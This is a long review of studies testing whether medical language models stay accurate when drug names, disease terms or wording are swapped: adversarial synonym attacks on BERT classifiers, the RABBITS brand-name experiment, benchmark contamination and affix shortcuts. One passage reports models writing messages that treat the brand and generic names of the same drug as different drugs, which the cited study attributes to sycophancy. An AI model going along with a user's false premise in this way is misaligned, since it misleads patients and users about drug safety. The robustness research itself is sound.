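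The classifier's result on an unedited article suggests why. The article reports a trial of anaesthetics for cataract surgery and contains the words "prospective" and "randomized", but the classifier gave the randomised-trial label a probability of only 0.452. An analysis of each word's influence on the prediction showed that much of the weight was on words about the topic, such as the drugs and the operation.

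Diagnosis models can be tested with the same paired design, reporting results by label and separating missed labels from wrong ones. The expected result is different, because changing a disease or symptom should often change the diagnosis. The concept swap therefore serves as a control. The size of the effect doesn't transfer either, because a model that fails to recognise a disease name may lose evidence needed for the diagnosis.

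### The most damaging wording

*BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) attacks classifiers that decide whether a sentence mentions a harmful side effect of a drug. Like TextFooler, it starts with the words that most affect the classifier's prediction. It replaces drug and disease names with synonyms from medical databases, and other words with suggestions from BERT. If no replacement changes the prediction, it misspells words or writes numbers as words.

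The attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 85% to 54% on medical sentences and from 83% to 44% on tweets. BioBERT's accuracy fell further, from 87% to 45% on medical sentences and from 86% to 37% on tweets. RoBERTa's fell least, from 86% to 70% and from 82% to 57%. In a separate comparison on two classifiers, word replacements alone lowered accuracy by about 35 points on average, and shuffling letters lowered it by about 38.

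These figures are much larger than the losses in the test by Moradi and colleagues, mainly because the attack tries changes until one causes an error. Some of the changes are also odd. In one sentence, the attack replaced "clozapine" with the Latin name "clozapinum" and "schizophrenia" with "dementia praecox", a name that psychiatrists dropped long ago. A classifier that fails on this sentence has a weakness, but few modern notes would expose it. Two biomedical experts labelled 100 attacked texts from each dataset and agreed with the original label for 90% of the medical sentences and 94% of the tweets, so most of the texts still supported the right answer.

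#### Label names in pathology reports

Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, had a good guess about which words mattered, so they didn't need to search for them. Their classifier sorted cancer pathology reports into 25 classes, mostly by the organ where the cancer was found. It was a convolutional network, an older design that detects patterns in a few neighbouring words. The class names, such as "breast" and "sarcoma", often appear in the reports, so the network could learn to detect them.

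The researchers trained it on 80% of 6,360 reports and edited the rest. In the table, micro F1 counts all reports together, and macro F1 gives each cancer class equal weight:

| Change to the test reports | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 94.0 |
| Selected class names misspelled | 92.3 | 88.2 |
| Every class name replaced with "lymphoma" | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Every class name replaced with "sarcoma" | 79.9 | 73.7 |
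| Every class name replaced with "breast" | 37.7 | 42.1 |
| "breast" added three times at the end | 23.4 | 20.3 |

"Breast" had by far the strongest effect, probably because breast cancer is one of the most common classes in the data. The network misclassified most reports when three extra words were added at the end, although such a small addition to a long report would hardly persuade a pathologist that a lung tumour was in the breast. Putting the same three words in random places lowered micro F1 only to 71.9, which fits a design that responds to neighbouring words.

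None of these edits swaps a term for a synonym, since "breast" and "lung" are different organs. The misspellings come closest. Four ways of misspelling the names gave exactly the same score because the network treated all the results as unknown words, as it would a synonym missing from its vocabulary. So the loss of about 4 points roughly indicates how much unfamiliar names for these cancers would lower this network's score. The reports evidently contained plenty of other evidence, although scores fell more for the rarer cancers. The estimate doesn't apply to BERT, which breaks an unfamiliar word into fragments it can still use.

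Two-part class names give a hint about synonyms. For "leukemia/lymphoma", one word affected the network and the other had almost no effect. "Lymphoma" occurs 90 times in the dataset and "leukemia" only three times. Across such names, the more frequent word tended to have the stronger effect, as expected of a classifier that learns its cues from labelled examples.

Fatehi and colleagues then retrained the network on reports without any class names. Micro F1 on the unedited test was 95.4, less than a point lower than before, and adding "breast" no longer reduced the score. The original network had relied heavily on words it didn't need. A large drop after a swap therefore shows what a model used, which may be much more than the task required.

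### Swapped terms as extra training data

Abdollahi, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Substituting clinical features using synthetic medical phrases*, swapped terms only in training. Their classifiers read hospital discharge notes and decided whether a patient had each of 16 conditions, so this study is among the closest to diagnosis. One program replaced phrases with the names of their UMLS concepts, and another replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a general English dictionary database. Adding the new notes from one program doubled the training data, and adding those from both tripled it.

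The table gives F1 for a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. Each score is an average over 30 training runs, tested on original notes:

| Condition | Original notes only | With WordNet notes | With UMLS notes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 49.4 | 63.2 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| Gout | 80.0 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| Osteoarthritis | 69.3 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 88.3 |
| Coronary artery disease | 95.5 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
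| Average of all 16 | 76.9 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 85.5 |

Medical synonyms may not explain these large gains, since the general dictionary helped almost as much as the medical database. The UMLS program also made absurd replacements. In a sample text, it changed "swift response" to "family apodidae response process", using the name of the bird family that includes swifts, and "il", short for interleukin, to "illinois (geographic location)". Abdollahi and colleagues remark that the generated notes helped even though some looked like nonsense to people.

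A simpler explanation is that the networks had too little training to begin with. For high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, the network trained on original notes had an F1 of 48.68. Only 25 of the 486 test patients had the condition, and a program that always answers "absent" gets the same score. Training on two or three times as many notes gives a network more updates in each pass through the data, whatever the notes contain. Control networks trained on duplicates of the original notes would have tested this explanation.

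Swapping terms may also help in some cases. The study's clinical review cites phrases such as "elevated blood pressure", which both programs can map to hypertension. But terms in the test notes were never swapped, so the scores don't measure whether the networks became less dependent on particular names.

#### Training on attacked texts

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, tested four biomedical encoders on five tasks, using both original texts and texts edited by programs that search for edits that hurt performance, including TextFooler. Word replacements lowered scores by 18.9 points on average, and character edits lowered them by 21.0. The researchers then fine-tuned the models again on a mixture of original and edited training texts.

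The next table shows the effect of training with word replacements, averaged over the four encoders. The attacked test texts include both word and character changes:

| Task | Original texts, before | Original texts, after | Attacked texts, before | Attacked texts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between diseases and treatments | 90.8 | 93.8 | 71.2 | 81.8 |
| Inference | 86.2 | 89.1 | 67.7 | 75.5 |
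| Sentence similarity | 87.3 | 90.6 | 68.4 | 74.9 |
| Role of a sentence in an abstract | 92.0 | 93.9 | 67.9 | 80.1 |
| Answering research questions | 82.5 | 85.0 | 63.4 | 72.2 |

The training recovered roughly a third to a half of the loss, and scores on original texts rose too. Training on misspellings helped more with the attacked texts and less with the original ones. Combining the two kinds of training gave the best results on both sets of texts. A new search against the retrained models would be a harder test because it could find their remaining weaknesses.

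The replacements came from word vectors, and some aren't medical synonyms. In one inference example, the first sentence describes an abnormal heart tracing and the second reads "The patient has an acute STEMI", a type of heart attack. After the program changed "acute" to "severe", BioBERT no longer classified the second sentence as implied by the first, and Moradi and Samwald counted this as an error. But "acute" means sudden or recent, and a tracing that supports an acute heart attack doesn't establish that it is severe, so BioBERT's new label was arguably right. Training a model to ignore such changes could make it worse at interpreting medical text.

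Later work supports the general idea and is more selective about what to change. *ACE-ICD* (2025) uses expanded acronyms as extra training data for assigning diagnosis codes. Ming and colleagues replaced medical terms with category markers in half of their training articles, which cut the share of correct labels lost in their hardest test from 25.4% to 20.6%. They also trained the encoder to make it harder for an extra classifier to guess an article's topic from the encoder's output. This second technique barely helped on its own, at 25.3%, but using both techniques cut the loss to 19.9%, and F1 on the original articles rose from 0.668 to 0.671. A diagnosis model can't use the second technique to hide diseases, because it has to predict them.

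### The size of synonym effects across tasks

The largest loss from a fixed set of synonyms comes from a task in which the replaced word is itself the answer. Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, ran an earlier version of their test on finding disease and chemical names, and also tried sentence similarity. The table sets their results for a BERT model pretrained on biomedical abstracts and hospital notes beside those for ClinicalBERT:

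| Task | Study | Original score | After synonym swaps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding disease names | Araujo and colleagues | 82.8 | 34.5 | −48.3 |
| Finding chemical names | Araujo and colleagues | 89.4 | 74.1 | −15.3 |
| Finding trial details | Moradi and colleagues | 73.6 | 65.5 | −8.1 |
| Sentence similarity | Moradi and colleagues | 83.7 | 75.3 | −8.5 |
| Inference | Moradi and colleagues | 82.4 | 77.8 | −4.5 |
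| Relations | Moradi and colleagues | 73.2 | 69.3 | −3.9 |
| Sentence similarity | Araujo and colleagues | 83.2 | 84.4 | +1.2 |

A model that has to mark disease names gets little help from the rest of the sentence when it doesn't recognise a name. In the relation and inference tasks, other words can make up for an unfamiliar term. Diagnosis from a long description is probably more like the relation and inference tasks, because most patients have several findings, but a short case that depends on one finding may be more like marking disease names. The comparison between tasks is rough because Araujo and colleagues changed every disease or chemical name their program found, while Moradi and colleagues made at most one change per text.

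Even the direction of the effect on sentence similarity varies between studies. Araujo and colleagues changed only one sentence in each pair and suggest that the new term sometimes matched the other sentence better. Chance may also have contributed. With a second version of their model, one measure of correlation rose from 0.829 to 0.869 while another fell from 0.813 to 0.666.

It is also unclear whether synonyms do more harm than misspellings. Araujo and colleagues tried two kinds of typing error, and synonyms did more damage than either for disease names but less for chemical names. The answer seems to depend on the task, the model and the source of the synonyms.

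The studies also reach different conclusions about whether medical pretraining protects a model. Mondal found that BioBERT and SciBERT, an encoder pretrained on scientific papers, were among the easiest to mislead, and suggests that familiarity with the vocabulary made them more sensitive to small changes. Moradi and Samwald found that the encoder pretrained on hospital notes scored best after most attacks on the two clinical tasks, and they credit that pretraining. Araujo and colleagues found that adding hospital notes to the pretraining made almost no difference to how well models handled synonym swaps. Each study compared models that differ in several ways, so none isolates the effect of medical text.

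The effect of training with swapped terms on original texts also varies. In the disease-name task, this training raised F1 on swapped texts from 34.5 to 80.8 but lowered it on original texts from 82.8 to 80.5. Moradi and Samwald saw gains on original texts in every task, while term diversification on DDXPlus, combined with paraphrasing, left the score on original texts almost unchanged. The quality of the swaps could explain some of the variation, since the program used for disease names accepted related terms as well as close synonyms.

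## Knowing that two drug names match, and using that knowledge

A patient's medication list often contains clues to a diagnosis. Someone who takes metformin probably has type 2 diabetes, and the clue is the same if the note calls the drug Glucophage, one of its brand names. A model has to know that Glucophage is metformin and apply what it knows about metformin when the text says only "Glucophage". A model can pass a test of matching the two names and still give worse answers when one replaces the other.

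Drug names are useful for testing whether a model that knows two names match also uses that knowledge, because databases such as RxNorm list the brand names of each generic drug. The experiments below all test large language models, not small classifiers.

### The RABBITS experiment

The best-known test is RABBITS, a 2024 experiment in which Gallifant and colleagues swapped drug names in exam questions using 525 brand-generic pairs. In addition to the physicians' reviews, they had GPT-4o check whether each brand's main ingredient was the generic drug and whether the brand was mainly for human rather than animal use. This check removed 1,247 brand names from their RxNorm list.

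The multiple-choice questions came from MedQA, which uses the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA, which uses Indian medical entrance exams. The swaps covered the answer options too. Exam writers overwhelmingly use generic names, so almost all the swaps replaced a generic name with a brand name. There were 816 of these in the 378 MedQA questions and 626 in the 348 MedMCQA questions. Only 29 swaps were possible in the other direction, too few to test.

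The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 23 models, with generic names and then with brand names:

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1 → 72.8 | 78.2 → 66.7 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.9 → 55.0 | 59.2 → 52.9 | −6.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 58.5 → 53.4 | 72.4 → 60.3 | −8.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7 → 83.3 | 86.5 → 79.9 | −4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 → 88.4 | 90.5 → 86.5 | −2.9 |
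| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.3 → 96.0 | 98.3 → 97.7 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 70.6 → 73.0 | 68.1 → 73.9 | +4.1 |
| Average of all 23 | −2.4 | −5.4 | −3.9 |

Accuracy fell by about 4 points on average. Llama-3-70B, one of the strongest open models of the time, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7% over the two exams. Commercial models usually lost less accuracy than open ones.

Some of these drops could be chance, but Llama-3-70B's drop on MedMCQA is too large for that. It answered 272 of the 348 questions correctly with generic names and 232 with brand names. McNemar's test gives the weakest result if as many answers as possible changed in both directions. In that case, all 76 wrong answers became right and 116 right answers became wrong, and the statistic is still

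$$\frac{(116 - 76)^2}{116 + 76} = \frac{1600}{192} \approx 8.3$$

A value that high would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000. The same calculation can't give a conclusive answer for GPT-4o, which lost a net 14 questions on MedMCQA and 7 on MedQA.

The commercial models' absolute scores look unreliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model, by 7 points, and Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro by almost 10. Something unusual in the scoring or the training data probably caused this. All the models date from June 2024 or earlier and have stronger successors, so the size of these drops is now mainly of historical interest.

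### Matching names under easy conditions

Gallifant and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test whether the models could match the brand and generic names of every swapped drug. The larger open models and the commercial ones were over 97% accurate.

Ignorance of the remaining 3% is too rare to explain Llama-3-70B's result. A MedMCQA question had about 1.8 swaps on average. If a model fails to recognise 3% of brand names, and failures are independent, the share of questions with at least one unrecognised name is about

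$$1 - 0.97^{1.8} \approx 5\%$$

Llama-3-70B lost a net 11.5% of the questions. Most of that loss must come from questions where the model could have matched every drug name if asked.

However, matching a drug name from a list is easier than recalling it. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 recent models on medical exam questions and found that hiding the answer options lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. A model might therefore match Glucophage to metformin when given four options, but fail to recall metformin when it reads "Glucophage" in a case. The 97% is closer to an upper limit on how often a model will use the right drug's properties when it reads a brand name.

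A later experiment by some of the same researchers shows more vividly that a model can know two drug names match without using that knowledge. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write messages that treated the brand and generic versions of 50 drugs as different drugs. One such request, "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol", makes no sense because Tylenol is acetaminophen. All five models could match the names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests and Llama-3-8B complied with 47. Even Llama-3-70B, the most resistant, refused fewer than half.

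Chen and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user even when the model has the facts to object. The effects of changing the prompt partly fit this explanation. When the prompt said that the model could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests. When the prompt also told it to recall the relevant facts about the drugs first, GPT-4o refused 47 and explained that both names meant the same drug. The increase suggests that the model does not always use the match between the names without being prompted. An exam question contains no false claim to go along with, so sycophancy can't explain the RABBITS results, but failure to apply a known match could.

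### Memorised exam questions

Gallifant and colleagues suggested *benchmark contamination* as another cause. Exam questions circulate widely online, and a model trained on them may have learned which answer goes with which text. If the model recalls answers partly from a question's wording, changing the drug names could lower its accuracy even though its medical knowledge had not changed.

To check for contamination, the researchers split each question into overlapping sequences of eight words or word pieces and searched for them in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Overlap was 99.21% for the MedQA test questions and 34.13% for the MedMCQA ones, but accuracy fell more than twice as much on MedMCQA. If the swaps lowered accuracy mainly by disrupting memorised wording, we would expect the larger drop on MedQA.

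Gallifant and colleagues nevertheless think contamination explains the pattern. A MedQA question describes a patient at length, so a model that has memorised it may still recognise it when two words change. That is plausible, but contamination could then explain either a large drop or a small one, so the comparison between the two exams is weak evidence of contamination.

Their check with OLMo-1.7-7B, a model trained only on Dolma, doesn't help much either. The swap left its MedQA score unchanged at 31.2% and lowered its MedMCQA score from 40.9% to 37.9%, or about ten questions. The MedQA score was already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had little room to fall, and the model had evidently memorised few of the answers even though almost all of the questions overlapped with its training text.

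The overlap figures may also exaggerate contamination, because exam cases share stock phrases. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) used a different measure, vector similarity, to search for training examples that closely resembled questions in several medical tests. Of the 12 suspicious pairs it found, eight shared only generic wording such as "A 45-year-old male presents with...". Long MedQA cases have many more chances of such a match than short MedMCQA questions.

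Asking a model to complete a question tests memory more directly. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gave models the first half of each question and had them write the second. The OpenAI models' text was typically 20% to 25% similar to the original, so they showed little sign of having memorised questions word for word, though they could still have memorised the answers. The open models' similarity scores were higher, which fits their larger drops in RABBITS. But most of the open models were also weaker, which might explain the larger drops without any memorisation.

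The best evidence for memorisation in RABBITS comes from versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned for medicine that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. After the swap, ordinary Llama-3-8B fell from 60% to 53%, while one fine-tuned version fell from 85% to 70%, about twice as much. This suggests that some of the fine-tuned version's advantage depended on the original wording. But it still led by 17 points after the swap, down from 25, so it kept about two thirds of its advantage.

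More recent models seem to depend less on remembered questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, but answered the others about as accurately. Reconstruction is an imperfect measure of memory, because a model can infer a question from distinctive options, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the question was new. The experiment also didn't swap any terms.

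#### A test with new questions

New questions remove most of the uncertainty about memorisation. In *TxAgent*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built 3,168 multiple-choice questions about drugs that the US regulator approved in 2024, covering topics such as dosage, warnings and use in pregnancy. They made one version of the set with brand names and another with generic names, leaving questions without a drug name unchanged.

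GPT-4o scored 77.3% with generic names, the best result of any model without access to outside information. The variance Gao and colleagues report for its scores implies about 70% with brand names. Memorised questions can't easily explain this gap of roughly 7 points, because the questions were new. The gap is larger than GPT-4o's drop in RABBITS, though the two tests differ too much for a close comparison.

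The researchers' own system, TxAgent, is a much smaller model that can look up drug labels and other databases. It scored 93.6% with brand names and 93.7% with generic ones. Looking up either name returns the same facts, so a model that can do this relies less on having learned them under both names.

### Rare brand names and missing clues

Brand names are harder partly because they are rarer in training text. Gallifant and colleagues counted drug names in four public text collections. In Dolma, the median generic name occurred 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. In the Pile, the medians were 28,074 and 19. Most of the training text about a drug's effects, dangers and uses therefore contains its generic name. A few sentences may be enough for a model to learn that Glucophage is metformin, but answering a question about kidney failure in a patient on Glucophage requires facts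 that appear in the training text mostly under the name metformin.

The type of question probably matters too. MedMCQA questions test a single fact, so the drug name can be the only useful information. A MedQA case also gives symptoms, test results and a medical history, which can make up for an unfamiliar name. This would explain the larger drop on MedMCQA without assuming that models had memorised the questions. It also agrees with the studies of smaller models, which lost the most accuracy when the task depended on a single term.

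A brand name can also leave out a clue that the generic name contains. *The Case for Reforming Drug Naming* explains that the World Health Organization requires generic names to include certain prefixes and suffixes that reveal a drug's chemistry or effect. For example, ertapenem and imipenem, which share the suffix "-penem", are both carbapenem antibiotics. Brand names don't have to follow this system.

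Suppose a model must pick which of four drugs reduces stomach acid by blocking the proton pump, and the correct option is omeprazole. It can do this without any information about omeprazole itself, because drugs with names ending in "-prazole" usually belong to this class. Replacing the name with "Prilosec" removes that clue, so the model needs information about the specific drug. The two names are equivalent to a pharmacist, so the swap is fair, but it makes the question harder for anyone with partial knowledge. A drop in accuracy may then show that the original score overstated how much the model had learned about the drug.

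RABBITS can't separate these explanations, because its brand names are both rarer and less informative. Researchers could separate them by testing several names for each drug, some common and some rare, some with a class ending and some without. *ColdDDI* (2026) uses part of this design to test whether predictions of drug interactions depend on the usual drug names. It substitutes up to three synonyms from the DrugBank database and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. It takes the synonyms in alphabetical order, which avoids selecting the ones that cause errors.

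### What a model infers from part of a name

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name? Morphological Shortcuts by LLMs in Pharmacology*, measured how much models rely on affixes in drug names. They took real affixes from an American Medical Association list, which gives an example drug for each, and joined them to invented stems. "Dimicillin", for example, combines the meaningless "dimi-" with the "-cillin" of penicillin antibiotics. A control word, "dimiglimto", has an invented ending as well. The researchers searched online for each invented drug name to check that no such drug existed.

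Ten models each did two tasks. In the first, the model had to identify the drug by choosing among the definition of the drug class its affix indicates, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug". In the second, it answered a question such as whether the drug was effective for a certain disease, and another language model judged whether the answer treated the drug as real.

Models chose the class definition, or treated the drug as real, more often for invented names with a real affix than for control words. The effect on definitions was stronger in larger models, including Gemini 3 Flash. It also appeared for names built from everyday words, such as "tablecillin". Asking models to reason before answering made them accept fewer invented drugs but reject slightly more real ones.

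Among Gemini 3 Flash's answers that treated an invented drug as real, only 1.8% expressed any uncertainty. The shares were higher for two smaller models, at 27.1% for OLMo 3 7B and 33.6% for the medical model Meditron3.

#### Separating the stem from the affix

A correct answer about an existing drug could come from its affix, its stem or knowledge of the complete name. To separate these, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name. In an invented example, a model gives these probabilities to the correct definition of ampicillin:

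| | Real affix | Invented affix |
|---|---|---|
| Real stem | ampicillin: 0.90 | ampiglimto: 0.20 |
| Invented stem | dimicillin: 0.70 | dimiglimto: 0.10 |

Call these probabilities $p_{RR}$, $p_{RN}$, $p_{NR}$ and $p_{NN}$. The first letter stands for the stem and the second for the affix, with $R$ for real and $N$ for invented. The total signal is how much more probable the definition becomes when the complete real name replaces the complete invented one:

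$$p_{RR} - p_{NN} = 0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$$

The *affix score* is the share of this signal that the real affix produces alone:

$$\frac{p_{NR} - p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.10}{0.80} = 0.75$$

The *stem score* does the same for the real stem:

$$\frac{p_{RN} - p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}} = \frac{0.20 - 0.10}{0.80} = 0.125$$

The *holistic score* is the remainder, which appears only when the real stem and the real affix occur together:

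$$\frac{p_{RR} - p_{NR} - p_{RN} + p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.70 - 0.20 + 0.10}{0.80} = 0.125$$

The three scores add up to one, and here the affix score makes up most of that total. If "dimicillin" had a probability of only 0.20, the affix score would be 0.125 and the holistic score 0.75, and the model would seem to represent ampicillin as a particular drug.

Mo and colleagues averaged each score over ten invented variants. They classified a drug by its highest score if that score exceeded the next highest by at least 0.1, and as mixed otherwise. If the total signal was not reliably above 0.1 across the variants, they put the drug in a separate "no signal" group, because the model hardly distinguished its name from nonsense.

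#### Results for 653 drugs

These scores require access to a model's probabilities, so the researchers calculated them only for three open models with about 7 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of the 653 drugs in each group:

| Model | Task | Complete name | Affix | Stem | Mixed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Definition | 18 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 59 |
| OLMo 3 | Treatment | 26 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 51 |
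| Qwen2.5 | Definition | 24 | 32 | 1 | 5 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 | Treatment | 29 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 40 |
| Meditron3 | Definition | 23 | 31 | 1 | 7 | 37 |
| Meditron3 | Treatment | 15 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 73 |

For OLMo 3, about 12% to 18% of the drugs were affix-driven and 51% to 59% produced no reliable signal. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the model, concluded in *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026) that OLMo 3 knows less about drugs than its answers suggest.

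That conclusion is reasonable for the definition task, where OLMo 3 chose the right definition for only about a fifth of the "no signal" drugs. But "no signal" doesn't always mean that the model doesn't know the drug. Meditron3 treats almost any string as a real drug when it answers a treatment question, so a real name can hardly raise the probability of a "yes" any further. For this model, the 73% mainly reflects a tendency to answer "yes".

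An affix often identifies a drug's class, so relying on it is not always a fault, but it can't distinguish the drug from others in that class. With real names, OLMo 3 chose the right definition in 74% of tests on drugs it seemed to know by their affixes, and in 76% on drugs it seemed to know by their complete names. The gap was wider on treatment questions, where it recognised the drug as real in 59% of cases for the first group and 70% for the second.

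Antazoline is an antihistamine for allergic eye inflammation, but its name has the same ending as naphazoline, which narrows blood vessels. When the researchers asked OLMo 3 whether antazoline was effective for allergic eye inflammation, the model wrongly described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels and said it was not a standard treatment. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27, which is possible because versions of the name with an invented stem raised the probability more than the real name did.

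The models also rarely mentioned the affix when they explained their answers. OLMo 3 chose the affix's class for 56 of 70 affix-driven drugs, but mentioned the affix in only 3 of those 56 explanations. A model's explanation is therefore a poor way to tell whether it relied on part of a name.

Ai2 also reports that OLMo 3 relied more on the affix for drugs that were rarer in its training text. The detailed results support this for definitions, where affix score and frequency had a weak but clear correlation of −0.21. For treatment questions, the correlation was −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. In both tasks, more frequent drugs tended to have higher holistic scores, as one would expect if a model needs many examples to learn about a particular drug.

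Mo and colleagues found evidence inside OLMo 3 that the affix causes these answers. They ran the model on a completely invented name and copied in internal values from a run on a name with the real affix. This made the affix's class more probable, especially when the values came from the end of the drug name in layers 2 to 10 of the model's 32. Copying values from a name with only the real stem had much less effect. A similar experiment on Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern, but it is unknown whether much larger models work this way.

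If affixes explain part of the RABBITS drop, a brand-name swap should lower performance more on affix-driven drugs than on drugs a model knows by their full names. Researchers could test this by calculating the scores for the RABBITS drugs and comparing the drops in the two groups.

### Chinese drug names

Names can also suggest the wrong facts, as with New Snow Tablets, which contain no snow. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, most of them small, on 220 traditional Chinese medicines. Asked to list ingredients, the models often gave those mentioned in the name and omitted or invented the rest. One model listed only saiga horn for Saiga Horn Capsules, which have ten ingredients.

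The researchers also showed each model a drug name with a list of ingredients and asked whether they matched. Half of the lists were correct, and in the others, half of the ingredients were wrong. Most models scored close to 50%, but several answered "yes" to every question, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models use names. Some errors in the listing task were also unrelated to names. For example, one model listed liquorice as an ingredient in 153 of the 220 medicines, although only 55 contain it.

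When the researchers gave a general Chinese model relevant entries from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia, its accuracy on the matching task rose from 50% to 82%. As with TxAgent, a reference work made up for much of what the model had not learned about the drugs.

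## Patients' words and clinicians' words

Swapping a drug name changes only a word or two of a text, whereas a patient's own account of an illness differs from a clinician's in almost every way. Someone with epigastric pain and type 2 diabetes may say that their stomach hurts and that they have "sugar". They also speak in the first person, mention things in the order they remember them, and add worries about work or a guess at the cause.

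A patient's account differs from a doctor's note in register as well as in medical terms. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) defines a register as a style of vocabulary and syntax that changes a text's form but not its meaning. Swapping medical terms changes part of the vocabulary and leaves the syntax unchanged.

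A model may misdiagnose from a patient's account because it doesn't recognise the patient's words or because of something else in the account. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study Finds Large Language Models Are Less Accurate Analyzing Patient-Written Summaries* describes an older test of ten language models on 63 genetic conditions. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced medical terms with common words, although seven of the ten models still did better than Google searches. The models were also less accurate on summaries that patients had written, but those summaries were new texts, so the test can't show how much of that drop came from vocabulary.

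### Ten ways to reword an exam question

Alkaeed and colleagues built their benchmark from 100 questions in MedQA and 100 in DiagnosisQA, another multiple-choice set. They used GPT-4o-mini to reword each question in ten ways. Four of these change terms: expanding abbreviations, abbreviating terms, turning clinical language into lay language, and turning lay language into clinical language. The other six change the sentence order, the grammatical voice, the way the final question is asked, the documentation style, the layout, or the amount of repetition.

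Of the 2,000 versions, 1,761 passed the two-way entailment test and the reviews by language models and a clinician. The researchers then tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, seven general and nine trained further on medical text. They took the most probable of the five option letters as each model's answer instead of having the model write one. This method gives the same result on every run, so a changed answer can't be due to random choice of tokens.

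Average flip rates ranged from 7% to 17%, depending on the model and the question set. Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80% of the DiagnosisQA questions correctly, had a flip rate of 7% on that set and 12% on MedQA.

The flips were concentrated in a minority of questions. About nine versions of each question survived the checks. If each version had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, the share of questions with at least one change would be

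$$1 - 0.93^{9} \approx 48\%$$

Rewording the DiagnosisQA questions made Llama 3.1 8B switch between right and wrong on only 20% of them. This figure excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, but a model that is right 80% of the time makes few of those. So for most questions, none of the rewordings changed the model's answer. For the rest, two options probably had similar probabilities before the rewording.

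Counting only switches between right and wrong can also make a weak model look stable. Qwen2.5 1.5B switched on 15% of the MedQA questions, the lowest share of any model. But it answered only 29% of them correctly, when guessing among five options would give 20%, so few of its answers could switch from right to wrong.

#### Lay language compared with abbreviations

Rephrasing the final question was among the most disruptive changes for many models, even though it can leave every medical term unchanged. Replacing clinical language with lay language was similarly disruptive, especially on MedQA. Expanding or introducing abbreviations changed fewer answers, as did switching from active to passive voice.

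This doesn't mean a lay term is harder for a model than an abbreviation, because putting a whole question into lay language usually replaces several terms, while the same question may contain only one or two abbreviations. The answer options also stayed in clinical language, so a model might have to connect "heart attack" in the question with "myocardial infarction" in an option. That difficulty comes partly from the exam format, since a patient who types symptoms into a chatbot supplies no options.

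#### Medical training and compressed models

Alkaeed and colleagues paired seven medical models with general models of the same family and size. Over two question sets, this gave 14 comparisons of flip rates. Only one difference was statistically significant: on MedQA, the medical version of Qwen2.5 7B had a flip rate about 5 points higher than the ordinary version, with a p-value of 0.0235. Even if medical training made no difference to any model, the chance of at least one result that extreme in 14 independent comparisons would be

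$$1 - (1 - 0.0235)^{14} \approx 28\%$$

These comparisons provide no good evidence that medical training makes a model more or less sensitive to wording. With 100 questions per set, they could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

Some of the instability came from storing each model weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which the researchers did to save memory. When they reran eight of the larger models at 16 bits, flip rates ranged from 3% to 14%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate on DiagnosisQA dropped from 7% to 3%, and MedLLaMA3 8B's rate on MedQA dropped from 16% to 10%, but most of the other rates changed by 3 points or less. Anyone who runs a compressed model on a local computer should test that version, because results for the full model may be too favourable.

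A user would get little warning of errors from the models' confidence. Mistral 7B answered 38% of the original MedQA questions correctly, with an average confidence of 91%. Across all the models, rewording the questions changed confidence by only 4 to 9 points on average.

### One case in three voices

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) used the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rewrite 1,000 whole MedQA cases in three versions each. The cases ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a further test. The clinical version reads like a doctor's summary. In the "socioeconomic" version, a patient who is worried about money and work tells the story. In the "cultural" version, the patient talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors.

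The researchers automatically checked each retelling for every original fact and regenerated any that failed. Three physicians then rated 300 retellings and found no missing or altered facts.

The three sets of texts still differed in several ways. The accuracy figures below are averages over 12 open models with 3 to 24 billion weights:

| | Clinical | Socioeconomic | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
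| Accuracy | 63.5% | 54.6% | 53.1% |
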